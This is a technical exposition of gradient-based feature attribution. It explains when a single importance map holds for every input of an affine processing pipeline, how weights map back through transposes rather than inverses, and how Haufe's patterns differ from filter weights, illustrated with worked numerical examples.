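# Local and global gradient attribution: when one importance map holds for every input of a processing pipeline

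## What does a gradient say about one input, and what would one map for all inputs be?

Gradient attribution is a family of methods for explaining what a fitted model computes. The analyst takes the derivative of the model's output with respect to each input feature and treats these derivatives as a map of importance. A large derivative means that a small change in that feature changes the output a lot. The analyst computes each map at one particular input, but people who study models often want a single map that describes the model for every input. Whether such a map exists depends on the operations between input and output.

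Raw measurements usually go through several steps before they yield a prediction. An analysis of brain recordings might subtract each sensor's mean and divide by its spread, project thousands of readings onto a few dozen components, pass those through a neural network, and combine the network's outputs into one predicted number. A fixed chain of such steps is a pipeline, and each step is a stage. "Fixed" means that fitting is over and the sensor means, projection and network weights no longer change, so the same input always yields the same output. The input space is the space of raw measurements, such as pixels, voxels or sensor readings. Importance maps are most useful there, because a neuroscientist can draw one weight per sensor on a picture of the head but can do little with a weight on one component of a projection.

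### From a slope to a Jacobian

For a function of one number, the derivative at a point is the slope of the tangent, which is the change in output per unit of input as the step shrinks toward zero. When the input has several features, the partial derivative for one feature is the slope along that feature with the others held fixed. The gradient is the list of all the partial derivatives of one output number, taken at one input. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) explains how the gradient predicts the effect of any small step. The sum of each feature's change times its partial derivative approximates the change in the output, with an error that shrinks faster than the step does. A pipeline with several outputs has one gradient per output, and the matrix with these gradients as its rows is called the Jacobian.

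The chain rule gives the Jacobian of a whole pipeline from those of its stages. For n stages and an input x,

J(x) = Jₙ ⋯ J₂ J₁,

with the first stage on the right. The order matters, and the factors need not be square: a projection from 5,000 sensors to 40 components has a Jacobian with 40 rows and 5,000 columns. What the short notation hides is that each factor is the derivative of its stage *at the value that reaches that stage*. J₁ belongs to x itself, J₂ to the output of the first stage, J₃ to the output of the second. So the input can affect every factor in the product. *Derivatives and inverse of a linear-nonlinear multi-layer spatial vision model* (2016) writes the Jacobian of a model of human vision as exactly this kind of product, and there too each factor in general depends on the point.

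A small pipeline makes this concrete. Take two raw features, x₁ and x₂. The first stage rescales them to u₁ = x₁/10 and u₂ = x₂/2, the second squares each number, and the third reads out the first square plus three times the second. The stage Jacobians are

- J₁ = diag(0.1, 0.5), the same for every input;
- J₂ = diag(2u₁, 2u₂), which changes with the values coming out of the first stage;
- J₃ = (1, 3), again the same for every input.

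At x = (10, 2) the rescaled values are (1, 1), so J₂ = diag(2, 2) and the gradient is (0.2, 3). Putting the raw values 10 and 2 into J₂ would wrongly give (2, 6). At x = (300, 2) the rescaled values are (30, 1) and the gradient is (6, 3). The pipeline is the same for both inputs, but the second feature has fifteen times the weight of the first at (10, 2) and half its weight at (300, 2).

In the same example, the gradient gives a good estimate for a small change in x₁ but a poor one for a large change. At (10, 2) the output is 4. Raising x₁ by 1 adds 0.21, close to the gradient's estimate of about 0.2. Raising x₁ by 290 adds 899, while the gradient's estimate is 58.

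Software rarely builds these matrices. Reverse-mode automatic differentiation runs the pipeline forward once, stores the value that reaches each stage, and then works backwards from the output, multiplying by each stage's derivatives. According to the textbook, this takes about twice as much computation as running the pipeline, regardless of the number of input features, whereas changing each feature slightly in turn takes one extra run per feature. However, the memory required grows with the number of stages, because the backward pass needs the stored values to compute the derivatives.

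### Local maps and a global map

A local map is the gradient at one input, with one entry per input feature. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009) gave an early version for classifiers, the "explanation vector", which is the gradient of the predicted class probability at one data point. They tried it on a classic set of 150 irises, each described by the length and width of its petals and sepals, where the task was to tell *Iris versicolor* from two other species. Their nearest-neighbour classifier produced only labels, so they fitted a smooth approximation to it and took the gradients of the approximation. The vectors for the other two species both pointed towards *versicolor*, but from different sides. *Iris setosa* is distinguished from *versicolor* by its smaller petals and *Iris virginica* by its larger ones, so no single signed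 weight on petal size fits both.

Baehrens and colleagues observed that most earlier work had described the importance of features jointly for a whole training set. Effects like these can cancel in such a description.

The local map reached deep image classifiers through Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They began with a linear model, whose score for a class is a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, and remarked that the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network's score is far from linear. But near any one image a linear function approximates it, and the weights of that function are the derivatives of the score at the image. Simonyan and colleagues computed these in a single backward pass and rearranged them into the shape of the picture. (They plotted absolute values, which discards the direction of each effect.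 A local map as defined above keeps the signs.)

Linear weights were convenient because they were the same for every image. Derivatives are interpreted in the same way as those weights but lack this property. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) warned that the map may look very different after moving a single pixel, whereas a linear model describes global relationships between inputs and outputs. He did not measure how often this happens.

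A global map is one set of input-space weights meant to describe the pipeline for all inputs. If the local maps at all inputs coincide, any one of them can serve as the global map with no loss of information. This happens, for example, when every stage is affine, meaning that it multiplies its input by a fixed matrix and adds a fixed offset. If the local maps differ, a global map has to summarize them. The obvious candidate is the mean gradient, the average of the local maps over a stated set of inputs. For the two inputs in the squaring example, the mean gradient is (3.1, 3), which makes the features look about equally important, although they aren't at either input.

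So for any pipeline, we need to find out whether the local maps are the same at all inputs and, if not, what we can still learn from one map.

A network with one hidden layer shows why the map can vary between inputs. Its Jacobian is A₂ D(x) A₁, where A₁ and A₂ are the weight matrices and D(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of each hidden unit's activation function at the value reaching that unit. Only D(x) depends on the input, so every input would have the same map if those slopes were constant.

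### A second meaning of "local" and "global"

Some papers use "local" and "global" for a different distinction. *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) calls a method local if it measures how the output responds to tiny changes around the input, and global if it measures how much each feature contributes to the output relative to a baseline, a reference input that stands for the feature's absence. *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2019) uses the terms the same way.

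Ancona and colleagues illustrate it with a model of the capital C that two investments will yield after ten years:

C = 1.05 x₁ + 10 x₂.

The gradient is (1.05, 10), so the next dollar is best put into the second investment, where it returns nearly ten times as much as in the first. Suppose an investor has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second. The final capital is $115,000, of which the first investment supplied $105,000 and the second $10,000. (The paper prints the last figure as $1,000, which is inconsistent with its own total.) Ranked by contribution, the first investment leads by a factor of more than ten. Both rankings are correct. They differ, even though the model is linear, because the gradient gives the return per dollar, while the contribution is that return multiplied by the number of dollars invested.

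The example also shows how sharply the two vocabularies conflict. In Ancona and colleagues' terms, the sensitivities (1.05, 10) are the *local* attribution, even though they are the same for every investor. The *global* attribution is the set of contributions ($105,000, $10,000), which are specific to one investor. Somebody who had put $1,000 into the first investment and $100,000 into the second would have contributions of $1,050 and $1,000,000.

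From here on, local and global refer only to the range of inputs for which a map holds, and sensitivity and contribution are the terms for the other distinction. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in the review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, similarly distinguish explaining a model as a whole from explaining one prediction. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, also separate the scope of an explanation from the choice between sensitivity and attribution.

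### Two ways to compute contributions

Gradient times input multiplies the value of each feature by its partial derivative at that input:

xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ(x).

Integrated gradients averages each partial derivative along the straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x and multiplies the average by the feature's change from the baseline:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the second method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. They noted that practitioners already debugged linear models by looking at each coefficient times its feature value, so gradient times input is the natural first attempt for a deep network.

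In a linear model, the two formulas agree if the baseline is zero. If f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + b, the partial derivative for feature i is wᵢ at every point. Its average along any line is therefore wᵢ, and both formulas give wᵢxᵢ. For the investor, both give $105,000 and $10,000. The contributions add up to f(x) − f(0), the change from the baseline. This property, called completeness, means that the attributions, together with the input, account for the whole output or for its change from a baseline. Ancona and colleagues proved that three further methods give the same answer in linear models, and *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) derives gradient times input for linear models from three axioms, including completeness.

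Gradient times input depends on the baseline, the input that counts as zero. Suppose the first stage of the investment pipeline subtracts the average portfolio, say $90,000 in the first investment and $2,000 in the second. Multiplying gradient by input after that stage gives $10,500 for the first investment and −$10,000 for the second, which is negative because this investor holds less of it than average. The gradient is still (1.05, 10). Higgs and colleagues describe the same shift in pipelines that normalise their inputs, where the implicit baseline is the mean state, which may never occur.

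Contributions divide up an existing output, but they are also easy to misread as a direction for changing it. *Explaining El Niño Forecasts with the Average Gradient Outer Product* (2026) has a two-feature example that amounts to f = x₁ − x₂ at the input (1, −1). Each feature contributes +1, so integrated gradients with a zero baseline returns (1, 1). But a step along (1, 1) raises both features equally and leaves the output unchanged. A step along the gradient, (1, −1), does change the output, so anyone who wants to know how to change it needs the sensitivities.

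For nonlinear models, the two formulas can give different results. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The function rises with slope 1 from x = 0 to x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the output is 1, up from 0 at the baseline x = 0, but the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero. Integrated gradients averages the slope along the path from the baseline, which is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average of 0.5 by the input change of 2 gives the full output change of 1. The zero gradient correctly shows that a small change in x at 2 has no effect on the output, but it doesn't measure how much x contributed to the output.

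Gradient times input is still used. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compares it with other methods on language models and describes it as integrated gradients with a single step. Researchers working on language models rediscovered the method and called it attribution patching.

Higgs and colleagues measured how far sensitivity and contribution diverge in a network trained to forecast the Lorenz system, three equations that produce chaotic motion. The network predicted the state a quarter of a time unit ahead almost perfectly (R² = 0.9999). At 500 states, they computed scores for every pairing of the three inputs with the three outputs. The gradients were nearly uncorrelated with the scores from the family of methods that includes gradient times input, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. This is partly because two of the three Lorenz variables are negative about as often as positive,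 so multiplying a gradient by them often flips its sign. But with the signs removed, the correlation still rose to only 0.35 at most. One three-variable system cannot show how large the gap is in other systems, but it is enough to rule out reading a gradient map as a table of contributions.

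## When is the same map exact for every input?

A differentiable pipeline has the same map at every input in a connected set if and only if the whole pipeline is affine there, meaning that its output is a fixed weighted sum of the raw features plus a constant. The map is the list of those weights. Multiplying the matrices of affine stages shows that they give a constant map. Conversely, integrating a constant map shows that the pipeline is affine.

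### Affine stages give a constant map

Let the first two stages have matrices A₁ and A₂ and offsets b₁ and b₂. Together they compute

A₂(A₁x + b₁) + b₂ = A₂A₁x + (A₂b₁ + b₂),

which is affine again. Repeating the step for n stages gives

f(x) = Aₙ ⋯ A₂A₁x + c,

where the constant c collects the offsets of all the stages, each multiplied by the matrices that come after it. The Jacobian is Aₙ ⋯ A₁. Every factor is a fixed matrix, so the product is the same for every input.

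The offsets drop out because adding a constant to an output does not change how the output responds to the input. Srinivas and Fleuret note that a linear model of D features has D + 1 parameters, so a map with D entries must leave one out. The map therefore gives the difference between the outputs for two inputs, but not either output alone.

Here is a full example. Two raw features have training means of 10 and 100 and standard deviations of 2 and 20. The pipeline has three stages:

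- standardise: z₁ = (x₁ − 10)/2 and z₂ = (x₂ − 100)/20;
- project: s = 0.6z₁ + 0.8z₂;
- read out: y = 5s + 1.

The stage Jacobians are diag(0.5, 0.05), (0.6, 0.8) and 5. Their product is

5 × (0.6, 0.8) × diag(0.5, 0.05) = (1.5, 0.2).

To find the constant, put in the training means. Both z's are then zero, so y = 1, while 1.5 × 10 + 0.2 × 100 = 35. The constant must be −34:

y = 1.5x₁ + 0.2x₂ − 34.

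At (12, 120), each feature is one standard deviation above its mean. The stages give z = (1, 1), s = 1.4 and y = 8, and the formula gives 18 + 24 − 34 = 8.

The map is also exact for large steps. For a step from (12, 120) to (300, 2), it gives a change of 1.5 × 288 − 0.2 × 118 = 408.4, which matches the pipeline's actual change from 8 to 416.4. In the earlier squaring example, the gradient was accurate only for small steps.

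### A constant map implies an affine pipeline

Suppose f is differentiable on an open, connected set of inputs and its gradient is the same list of weights w at every input in the set. "Open" means that for each input in the set, all sufficiently close inputs are also in the set, and "connected" means that the set is in one piece.

Fix a reference input a and take any other input x. In a connected open set, a broken line of finitely many straight segments joins the two without leaving the set, a fact that PlanetMath's *vanishing of gradient in domain* uses in its proof of a closely related theorem. Consider one segment, from p to q, and follow the output along it as φ(t) = f(p + t(q − p)), with t running from 0 to 1. By the chain rule, φ′(t) = w · (q − p), which does not depend on t. Integrating from 0 to 1 gives

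f(q) − f(p) = w · (q − p).

Now add up the segments. The values at the corners cancel, leaving f(x) − f(a) = w · (x − a), or

f(x) = w · x + b, with b = f(a) − w · a.

So f is affine. A pipeline with several outputs needs the same argument once for each row of its Jacobian.

A shorter proof uses an existing theorem. The University of Toronto course notes *the Mean Value Theorem* prove that a function with zero gradient throughout an open, path-connected set is constant. The function f(x) − w · x has zero gradient, so it equals some constant b.

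A constant gradient guarantees that the same map is exact for every input only if the domain is connected. UC Riverside's *Connectedness and partial differentiation* gives the standard counterexample for a disconnected domain, a function equal to 1 on one piece and 0 on the others, with zero gradient throughout. The map can also fail when the weight is nonzero. Suppose a pipeline with one feature computes 2x for inputs below 0 and 2x + 5 for inputs above 1, with no inputs in between. The weight is 2 at every input and correctly predicts every change within each piece. But going from −1 to 2 raises the output by 11, while the map predicts 6.

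Jumps in the output cause a similar problem. If a final stage rounds y to the nearest whole number, the gradient is zero wherever it exists, so every local map is the same map of zeros, even though the output depends on the input. The theorem does not apply because the pipeline isn't differentiable at the jumps, and removing those inputs splits the input space into separate strips.

### Which stages are affine?

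Many routine processing steps are affine, although some have close relatives that are not.

| Affine stage | Its fixed matrix | A similar step that is not affine |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling with stored training statistics | Diagonal, with 1 over each training standard deviation | Scaling by the spread of the current sample |
| Projection on principal components | One row of weights per component | Projection on components refitted to the data under study |
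| Fixed filter, such as a moving average | The same few weights, shifted along from row to row | Median filter |
| Fourier transform | Rows of cosines and sines | Power at each frequency |
| Subtracting a sample's own mean | 1 − 1/d on the diagonal and −1/d elsewhere, for d features | Also dividing by the sample's own spread |
| Batch normalisation at inference | Diagonal, from stored means and variances | Batch normalisation during training |

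Subtracting a sample's own mean belongs in the first column because the mean is a fixed weighted sum of the features, even though its value changes with the input. With three features, the first output is x₁ − (x₁ + x₂ + x₃)/3, which has the weights (2/3, −1/3, −1/3) for every input. The subtraction does change the map. If the later stages put weights (3, 1, 2) on the centred features, the weights on the raw features are (1, −1, 0). The raw weights always sum to zero, because adding the same amount to every feature cannot change the output.

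In the Fourier transform of four successive readings x₀, x₁, x₂ and x₃, the coefficient for one full cycle has real part x₀ − x₂ and imaginary part x₃ − x₁. Both parts are fixed weighted sums of the readings. The power at that frequency is the sum of their squares, and its derivative with respect to x₀ is 2(x₀ − x₂), which changes from one recording to the next.

Whether the same map is exact for every input can depend on how a stage is run, and batch normalisation is the clearest case. *Batch Normalization* (Ioffe and Szegedy, 2015) introduced it to speed up the training of neural networks. During training, it standardises each value with the mean and variance of the current batch of examples, then multiplies by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. An example's output therefore depends on the other examples in the batch. In a batch of two examples with different values, the standardised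 values are always 1 and −1 (ignoring ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero). A small change to either value therefore doesn't change its own output, so the derivative is zero.

At inference, when training is over, the network uses stored estimates E and Var of the mean and variance:

y = γ/√(Var + ε) · x + (β − γE/√(Var + ε)).

In inference mode, batch normalization multiplies x by a fixed slope and adds a fixed offset. With a stored standard deviation of 2 and γ = 1, the slope is 0.5 for every input. An analyst who leaves the network in training mode gets different maps that depend on the other examples in the batch.

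The same goes for preprocessing. The Python library scikit-learn separates fitting a preprocessing step from applying it. Its scaler (scikit-learn's *StandardScaler*) stores the training means and standard deviations for use on later data. Its principal component step (scikit-learn's *PCA*) projects new data on components extracted from the training set. If an analyst instead refits the scaler to each new recording, the standard deviations it divides by depend on that recording, and the argument for a constant map fails.

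Even with everything frozen, a constant map is specific to one fitted pipeline. The scikit-learn tutorial *Common pitfalls in the interpretation of coefficients of linear models* fits the same kind of wage model 25 times, each time to a different four fifths of a survey of 534 workers. Each fitted model uses one set of weights for all workers, but the weights on age and experience vary widely between fits, and when one is positive the other is negative. The two features are strongly correlated, so the data hardly determine how to divide the effect between them.

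### Weights go back through transposes, not inverses

Analysts often have weights for the last stage of a pipeline and want them for the raw features. Suppose the output is β · z + α, where z = Ax + b comes from an earlier affine stage. Substituting gives

β · (Ax + b) + α = (Aᵀβ) · x + (β · b + α),

where Aᵀ is the transpose of A, the matrix with rows and columns exchanged. Data go forward through A, and weights come back through Aᵀ. In the worked example, the readout weight 5 becomes (3, 4) on the standardised features and then (1.5, 0.2) on the raw ones, because the last step divides each weight by its standard deviation.

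The R package dimreduce does this in *Transform linear model coefficients to original feature space*. It multiplies the weights by the projection matrix, divides by the scales, and then subtracts each feature's centre times its new weight from the intercept. With the numbers above, the new weights are (1.5, 0.2) and the new intercept is 1 − 15 − 20 = −34.

Inverting the stages to get back to the raw features gives the wrong map, because the inverse of a stage recovers the data that would have produced a given output. For a standardising stage, the inverse multiplies by the standard deviation and adds the mean, which turns the weights (3, 4) into (16, 180). The second feature then has more than 11 times the weight of the first, when the first should have 7.5 times the weight of the second. The units are wrong because a weight should be in units of output per unit of feature, and 16 is in the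 units of the feature itself. Many stages also have no inverse. The projection in the example turns two numbers into one, and no formula can recover both from s.

Debian's *linear_model_patterns.py*, a copy of an example script from MNE, a Python package for analysing brain recordings, makes this mistake. The script fits a logistic regression to standardised magnetic recordings, then passes the fitted weights through the scaler's inverse transform to "reverse this normalization step". That multiplies each weight by a standard deviation when it should divide by it, and also adds the mean signal. If all the sensors had about the same spread and means near zero, the map would still have roughly the right shape, so the error is easy to miss. MNE also documents an option that returns a model's weights after "inverse transforming them" with the earlier steps of the pipeline. Users who want a gradient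 would need to check what that option does to the weights.

People may still confuse the inverse with the transpose partly because the two sometimes agree. They agree for any rotation, and nearly agree for ordinary principal component analysis, where the components are perpendicular and of unit length. Without whitening, the inverse transform in scikit-learn's *_base.py* multiplies by the same weights as the transpose and adds the mean, so the result is correct if the mean is left out. With whitening, the forward step also divides each component's score by its standard deviation, and the inverse multiplies by it. If a component has a standard deviation of 10 before whitening and a weight of 3 after it, the weight along that component's direction in the raw data should be 0.3, but the inverse gives 30.

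ELI5, a Python package for explaining models, can pass feature names through the standard scalers but leaves any rescaling of the weights to the user, according to its *scikit-learn* documentation. For a linear model fitted to standardised features with weights (3, 4), it would print 3 and 4 beside the names of the raw features. These weights are correct for a change of one standard deviation but not for a change of one raw unit.

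If automatic differentiation covers the whole pipeline, nobody has to work out how to undo the scaling. The backward pass multiplies by the transposed Jacobians and returns (1.5, 0.2).

### The whole chain must be affine, not every stage

A pipeline made entirely of affine stages has a constant map, by the first half of the theorem. A pipeline with non-affine stages can have one too, because the effects of those stages can cancel, or the inputs may never reach the values where those stages stop being affine. People sometimes misread the theorem as ruling this out.

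The simplest cancellation is a logarithm followed by an exponential, on positive inputs. The slope of the logarithm at x is 1/x and the slope of the exponential at log x is x, so their product is always 1. At x = 2 the slopes are 0.5 and 2, and at x = 100 they are 0.01 and 100. The chain stays affine if a constant k is added between the two stages, since exp(log x + k) is x times the constant e^k. Doubling the logarithm makes the chain nonlinear, since exp(2 log x) = x².

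Neural networks can cancel in the same way. Take two hidden units that receive z and −z, each followed by a ReLU, and subtract the second from the first:

ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z.

For positive z, the first unit is on and has slope 1, while the second is off and has slope 0. For negative z, the slopes are reversed. The slope matrix D(x) in the one-hidden-layer formula changes at zero, but the product A₂D(x)A₁ equals 1 on both sides. Neither ReLU has a derivative at z = 0, although their difference does. Software that sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, a common convention, would return a gradient of 0 there instead of 1.

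The same map can also be exact for every input when nothing cancels, if a non-affine stage acts as an affine one on all the inputs that matter. If we add a ReLU to the end of the worked example and consider only inputs with x₁ between 10 and 14 and x₂ between 100 and 140, the smallest y is 1, at (10, 100), because both weights are positive. The ReLU therefore leaves y unchanged, and the map is (1.5, 0.2) throughout the range. At (9, 90), outside the range, y is −2.5, so the output is 0 and the map is (0, 0).

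A claim that a map is constant needs a stated set of inputs and an argument that covers the whole set. Two different gradients within the set refute the claim, but a thousand identical ones don't prove it, because those inputs may all lie on the same side of a bend. In the ReLU example, the proof was that y is at least 1 everywhere in the range.

### When only the size of the map changes

Suppose the last stage of the worked example is a sigmoid instead, which turns y into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−y)). This is logistic regression on standardised and projected features. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so the gradient of the probability is

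p(1 − p) × (1.5, 0.2).

At (10, 95), y is 0, p is 0.5 and the map is (0.375, 0.05). At (12, 120), y is 8, p is about 0.9997 and the map is about (0.0005, 0.00007). The second map is about 750 times smaller than the first, so the pipeline's map isn't constant. But the first feature has 7.5 times the weight of the second in both maps, so they become identical when each is rescaled to make its largest entry 1.

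Here the analyst can get a constant map by using the log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), as the output instead of the probability. The log-odds equal y, and their map is (1.5, 0.2) for every input. A report of a classifier's map should therefore state whether the map is for the probability or for the score before the sigmoid.

The wage tutorial has the same structure. Its regression predicts the base-10 logarithm of the hourly wage, and a final stage raises 10 to that power. The weight on a year of education is 0.0547. This is a change in the logarithm, equivalent to a wage about 13% higher, although the tutorial describes it as dollars per hour. In dollars per hour, the derivative with respect to years of education is about 0.63 for a worker with a predicted wage of $5 an hour and about 2.52 for one at $20. The derivatives for all the other inputs are also four times as large for the second worker.

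Both pipelines compute one weighted sum of the features and then apply a function of one variable to it, so they have the form f(x) = g(w · x), known as a ridge function. By the chain rule, the gradient is g′(w · x) w, which is always a multiple of w. The multiple can be zero or negative. For example, if we square the worked example's output y, the map is (24, 3.2) where y is 8 and (−24, −3.2) where y is −8, so "the same direction" here means the same line, with either sign. An increasing g, such as the sigmoid or the exponential, never reverses the signs.

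On a convex set of inputs, functions of the form f(x) = g(w · x) are the only ones whose maps are all multiples of one vector w. A set is convex if it contains the straight segment between any two of its points. Suppose every gradient of f is a multiple of w, and take two inputs u and v with the same weighted sum, w · u = w · v. The segment between them lies in the set, and the slope of f along it is a multiple of w · (v − u), which is zero. So f(u) = f(v), which means the output depends only on the weighted sum, and g is the function that gives the output from that sum.

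In *Nonlinear dimension reduction for surrogate modeling using gradient information*, Bigoni, Marzouk and colleagues (2021) proved a more general version of this, where a curved function of the features can replace the weighted sum. Their version requires that any two inputs with the same weighted sum (or the same value of the curved function) be connected by a smooth path that stays within the set and keeps that value constant. For a weighted sum, such a path always exists if the set is convex.

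A connected set of inputs was enough for a constant map, but it is not enough here. Suppose the inputs are the plane with the vertical ray upwards from the origin removed, so that no input has x₁ = 0 and x₂ ≥ 0. This set is connected, because a path can go below the origin to get from one side of the ray to the other. Suppose also that f is 0 wherever x₂ ≤ 0, x₂² in the upper right and −x₂² in the upper left. Every gradient is a multiple of (0, 1), so every map points along x₂. Yet f is 1 at (1, 1) and −1 at (−1, 1), which have the same x₂, so f cannot be written as g(x₂) for a single function g. This problem seldom arises for a neural network that accepts any list of real numbers, since the set of all such lists is convex. It could arise if the analyst considers only inputs that resemble the training data.

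When a pipeline is a ridge function, a single gradient evaluated at any input reveals the direction of w, as *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (2013) observes. The gradient must not be zero, however. If y is 40, standard double precision rounds the sigmoid's output p to exactly 1, so p(1 − p) is computed as 0 and the direction is lost.

A single gradient cannot show that the pipeline is a ridge function. *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation* (Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues, 2016) gives a criterion that uses gradients at many inputs. It averages the squared slope of f along a direction v over the distribution of inputs. Squares are never negative, so if the gradient is continuous, the average is zero only when the slope along v is zero at every input in the distribution's range. If the average is zero for every direction perpendicular to w, all the gradients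 lie along w. If it is nonzero for a few of those directions, the output may still depend on only a few weighted sums, in which case all the gradients lie in the space spanned by the weights of those sums.

According to *A Riemannian View on Active Subspaces* (Grey, 2026), the criterion assumes that the input distribution covers the whole set and that the set has no thin "whiskers", parts with no volume where the function could vary without affecting the average. Even then, if two inputs differ only along v, a zero average guarantees equal outputs only when the segment between them stays inside the set. In the cut-plane example, the segment from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) crosses the cut, so the guarantee does not cover those two inputs.

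## What can be read from a map that never changes?

If a pipeline is affine, its map gives the exact change in the output for any change in the input. Analysts often also want to learn from the map which features carry information about what the pipeline predicts. For example, a neuroscientist whose pipeline predicts from brain recordings which hand a person imagines moving may want to know which sensors pick up that brain activity. The neuroscientist can't determine this from the weights, because the best pipeline may put a large weight on a sensor that picks up none of it.

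### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two sensors. One records a signal s plus a disturbance n, such as the heartbeat, and the other records only the disturbance:

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n.

Subtracting x₂ from x₁ gives exactly s, so the ideal readout has weights (1, −1). The two weights have the same magnitude, although x₂ alone is useless for predicting s.

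The weight on x₂ makes the estimate of s more accurate, so it is not a fitting error. Suppose s and n are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The best linear estimate of s from x₁ alone is x₁/2, which has a mean squared error of 0.5. Using both x₁ and x₂ reduces the error to zero.

Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024), a suppressor has no statistical association with the target but is related to a feature that has one. The paper gives the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Because normal blood pressure changes with age, a model may need age to judge whether a reading is high.

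A suppressor can get more weight than the informative feature. In another example from Haufe and colleagues, two classes of recordings differ in their average on the first sensor but not on the second, and the noise on the two sensors is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second sensor twice the weight of the first. Its output has a correlation of 0.92 with the class label, compared with 0.83 for the first sensor alone and 0.04 for the second alone.

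Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract the signal from the data. To find where the signal appears, they compute a pattern, which has one entry per feature. Each entry is the slope from a regression of that feature on the pipeline's output. For weights w, output ŷ and feature covariance matrix Σ, the pattern is

a = Σw / Var(ŷ).

In the two-sensor example, x₁ has variance 2, x₂ has variance 1 and their covariance is 1, so Σw = (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). The output is s, which has variance 1, so the pattern is also (1, 0). When the output is one unit higher, on average x₁ is one unit higher and x₂ is the same.

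*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (2023) derives the same zero for the suppressor in a two-feature classification problem. Permutation importance, which measures how much worse a model does after an analyst shuffles one feature, gives the suppressor a positive score in the same problem. Shuffling x₂ in the two-sensor example would also make the subtraction wrong.

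Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 sensors, where they knew the true pattern of the signal. A stronger distractor overlapped with the signal on some sensors. The patterns from three versions of logistic regression correlated with the true one at 0.96 to 0.99, whereas the weights correlated at 0.44 to 0.76. Penalising large weights brought the weights closer to the true pattern, but all three versions still put large weights on an area that contained only the distractor.

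The true pattern is unknown in real recordings, but physics can be used to check an estimate. Haufe and colleagues extracted five rhythms from the scalp recordings of a resting person. A single electrical source in the brain could account for each pattern almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, while the best single source for the weights reached only 0.27 to 0.56.

### What the pattern formula assumes

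The formula assumes a linear model of the data, x = aŷ + ε. After centring, each feature is a fixed multiple of the output plus noise that is uncorrelated with the output. Haufe and colleagues prove that exactly one pattern meets these conditions for any linear readout whose output varies, so the formula always returns an answer. But that answer may not show where the signal is if the readout has extracted the signal poorly.

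A poor readout can give a misleading pattern. Suppose someone uses x₁ alone, with weights (1, 0). The output is then s + n, and the pattern is (2, 1)/2 = (1, 0.5). Although x₂ contains no signal and the readout doesn't use it, its entry in the pattern is large because x₂ is correlated with the disturbance left in the output. Haufe and colleagues therefore recommend checking a readout's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. They also warn that if two brain processes tend to occur together, the pattern for one will include sensors that pick up only the other.

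The pattern depends on both the pipeline and the dataset, because Σ comes from data. Sometimes the pipeline hardly matters. Ordinary least squares, for example, sets the weights to Σ⁻¹ times the covariances between the features and the target, so multiplying by Σ leaves only those covariances. An analyst could have computed them one feature at a time without fitting a pipeline, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge. The equivalence is only approximate for penalised fits, and for methods without a known target the covariances cannot be computed.

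Looking at features one at a time can also miss information. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, give the example of a target that is the product of two independent features. If each feature is −1 or 1 with equal probability, neither alone helps to predict the product, but together they determine it. (The paper prints the values as 0 and 1, for which each feature does help.)

### When the weights are the right answer

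The weights, rather than the pattern, show what the pipeline responds to. Suppose the second sensor in the example slips and its readings rise by 3. The output falls by 3 because the sensor's weight is −1. An engineer who relied on the pattern would see a zero for that sensor and might not check it.

*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) concludes that examples like this refute the common view that linear models are easy to interpret. The weights (1, −1) completely describe how the pipeline responds to its input, so this conclusion is too strong unless "interpret" means locating information in the data. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, argues more generally that methods fail when people use them to answer questions they were not built to answer.

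Haufe and colleagues illustrate the same distinction with two users. A surgeon deciding where to cut needs to know where a brain function is located, and could remove the wrong tissue by relying on a classifier's weights. The designer of a brain-computer interface for a paralysed patient mainly needs an accurate readout, and therefore needs the filter. If researchers instead control the brain activity themselves, for instance by switching neurons on with light, and measure behaviour, then the weights that predict behaviour from the activity describe how the behaviour arises.

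Neither version gives the effect of changing something in the world, because a partial derivative holds the other features fixed and the world may not. Martin and Haufe describe patients who eat breakfast before a blood glucose test. In their simulation, glucose is

G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise,

where C is the carbohydrate in the breakfast and Y is 1 for patients with diabetes and 0 for the others. With the paper's noise level (a standard deviation of 10), the best prediction of diabetes has log-odds of 0.4G − 0.16C plus a constant. The map is the same for every patient, and its weight on carbohydrate is negative.

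Carbohydrate is a suppressor in this model, which uses it to subtract the part of the glucose reading that breakfast explains. Its negative weight therefore does not mean that breakfast protects against diabetes. If a clerk corrects the breakfast entry upwards by 10 units and leaves the glucose reading alone, the log-odds fall by 1.6. If the patient eats 10 units more, glucose also rises by 4, which adds 1.6 to the log-odds and cancels the fall.

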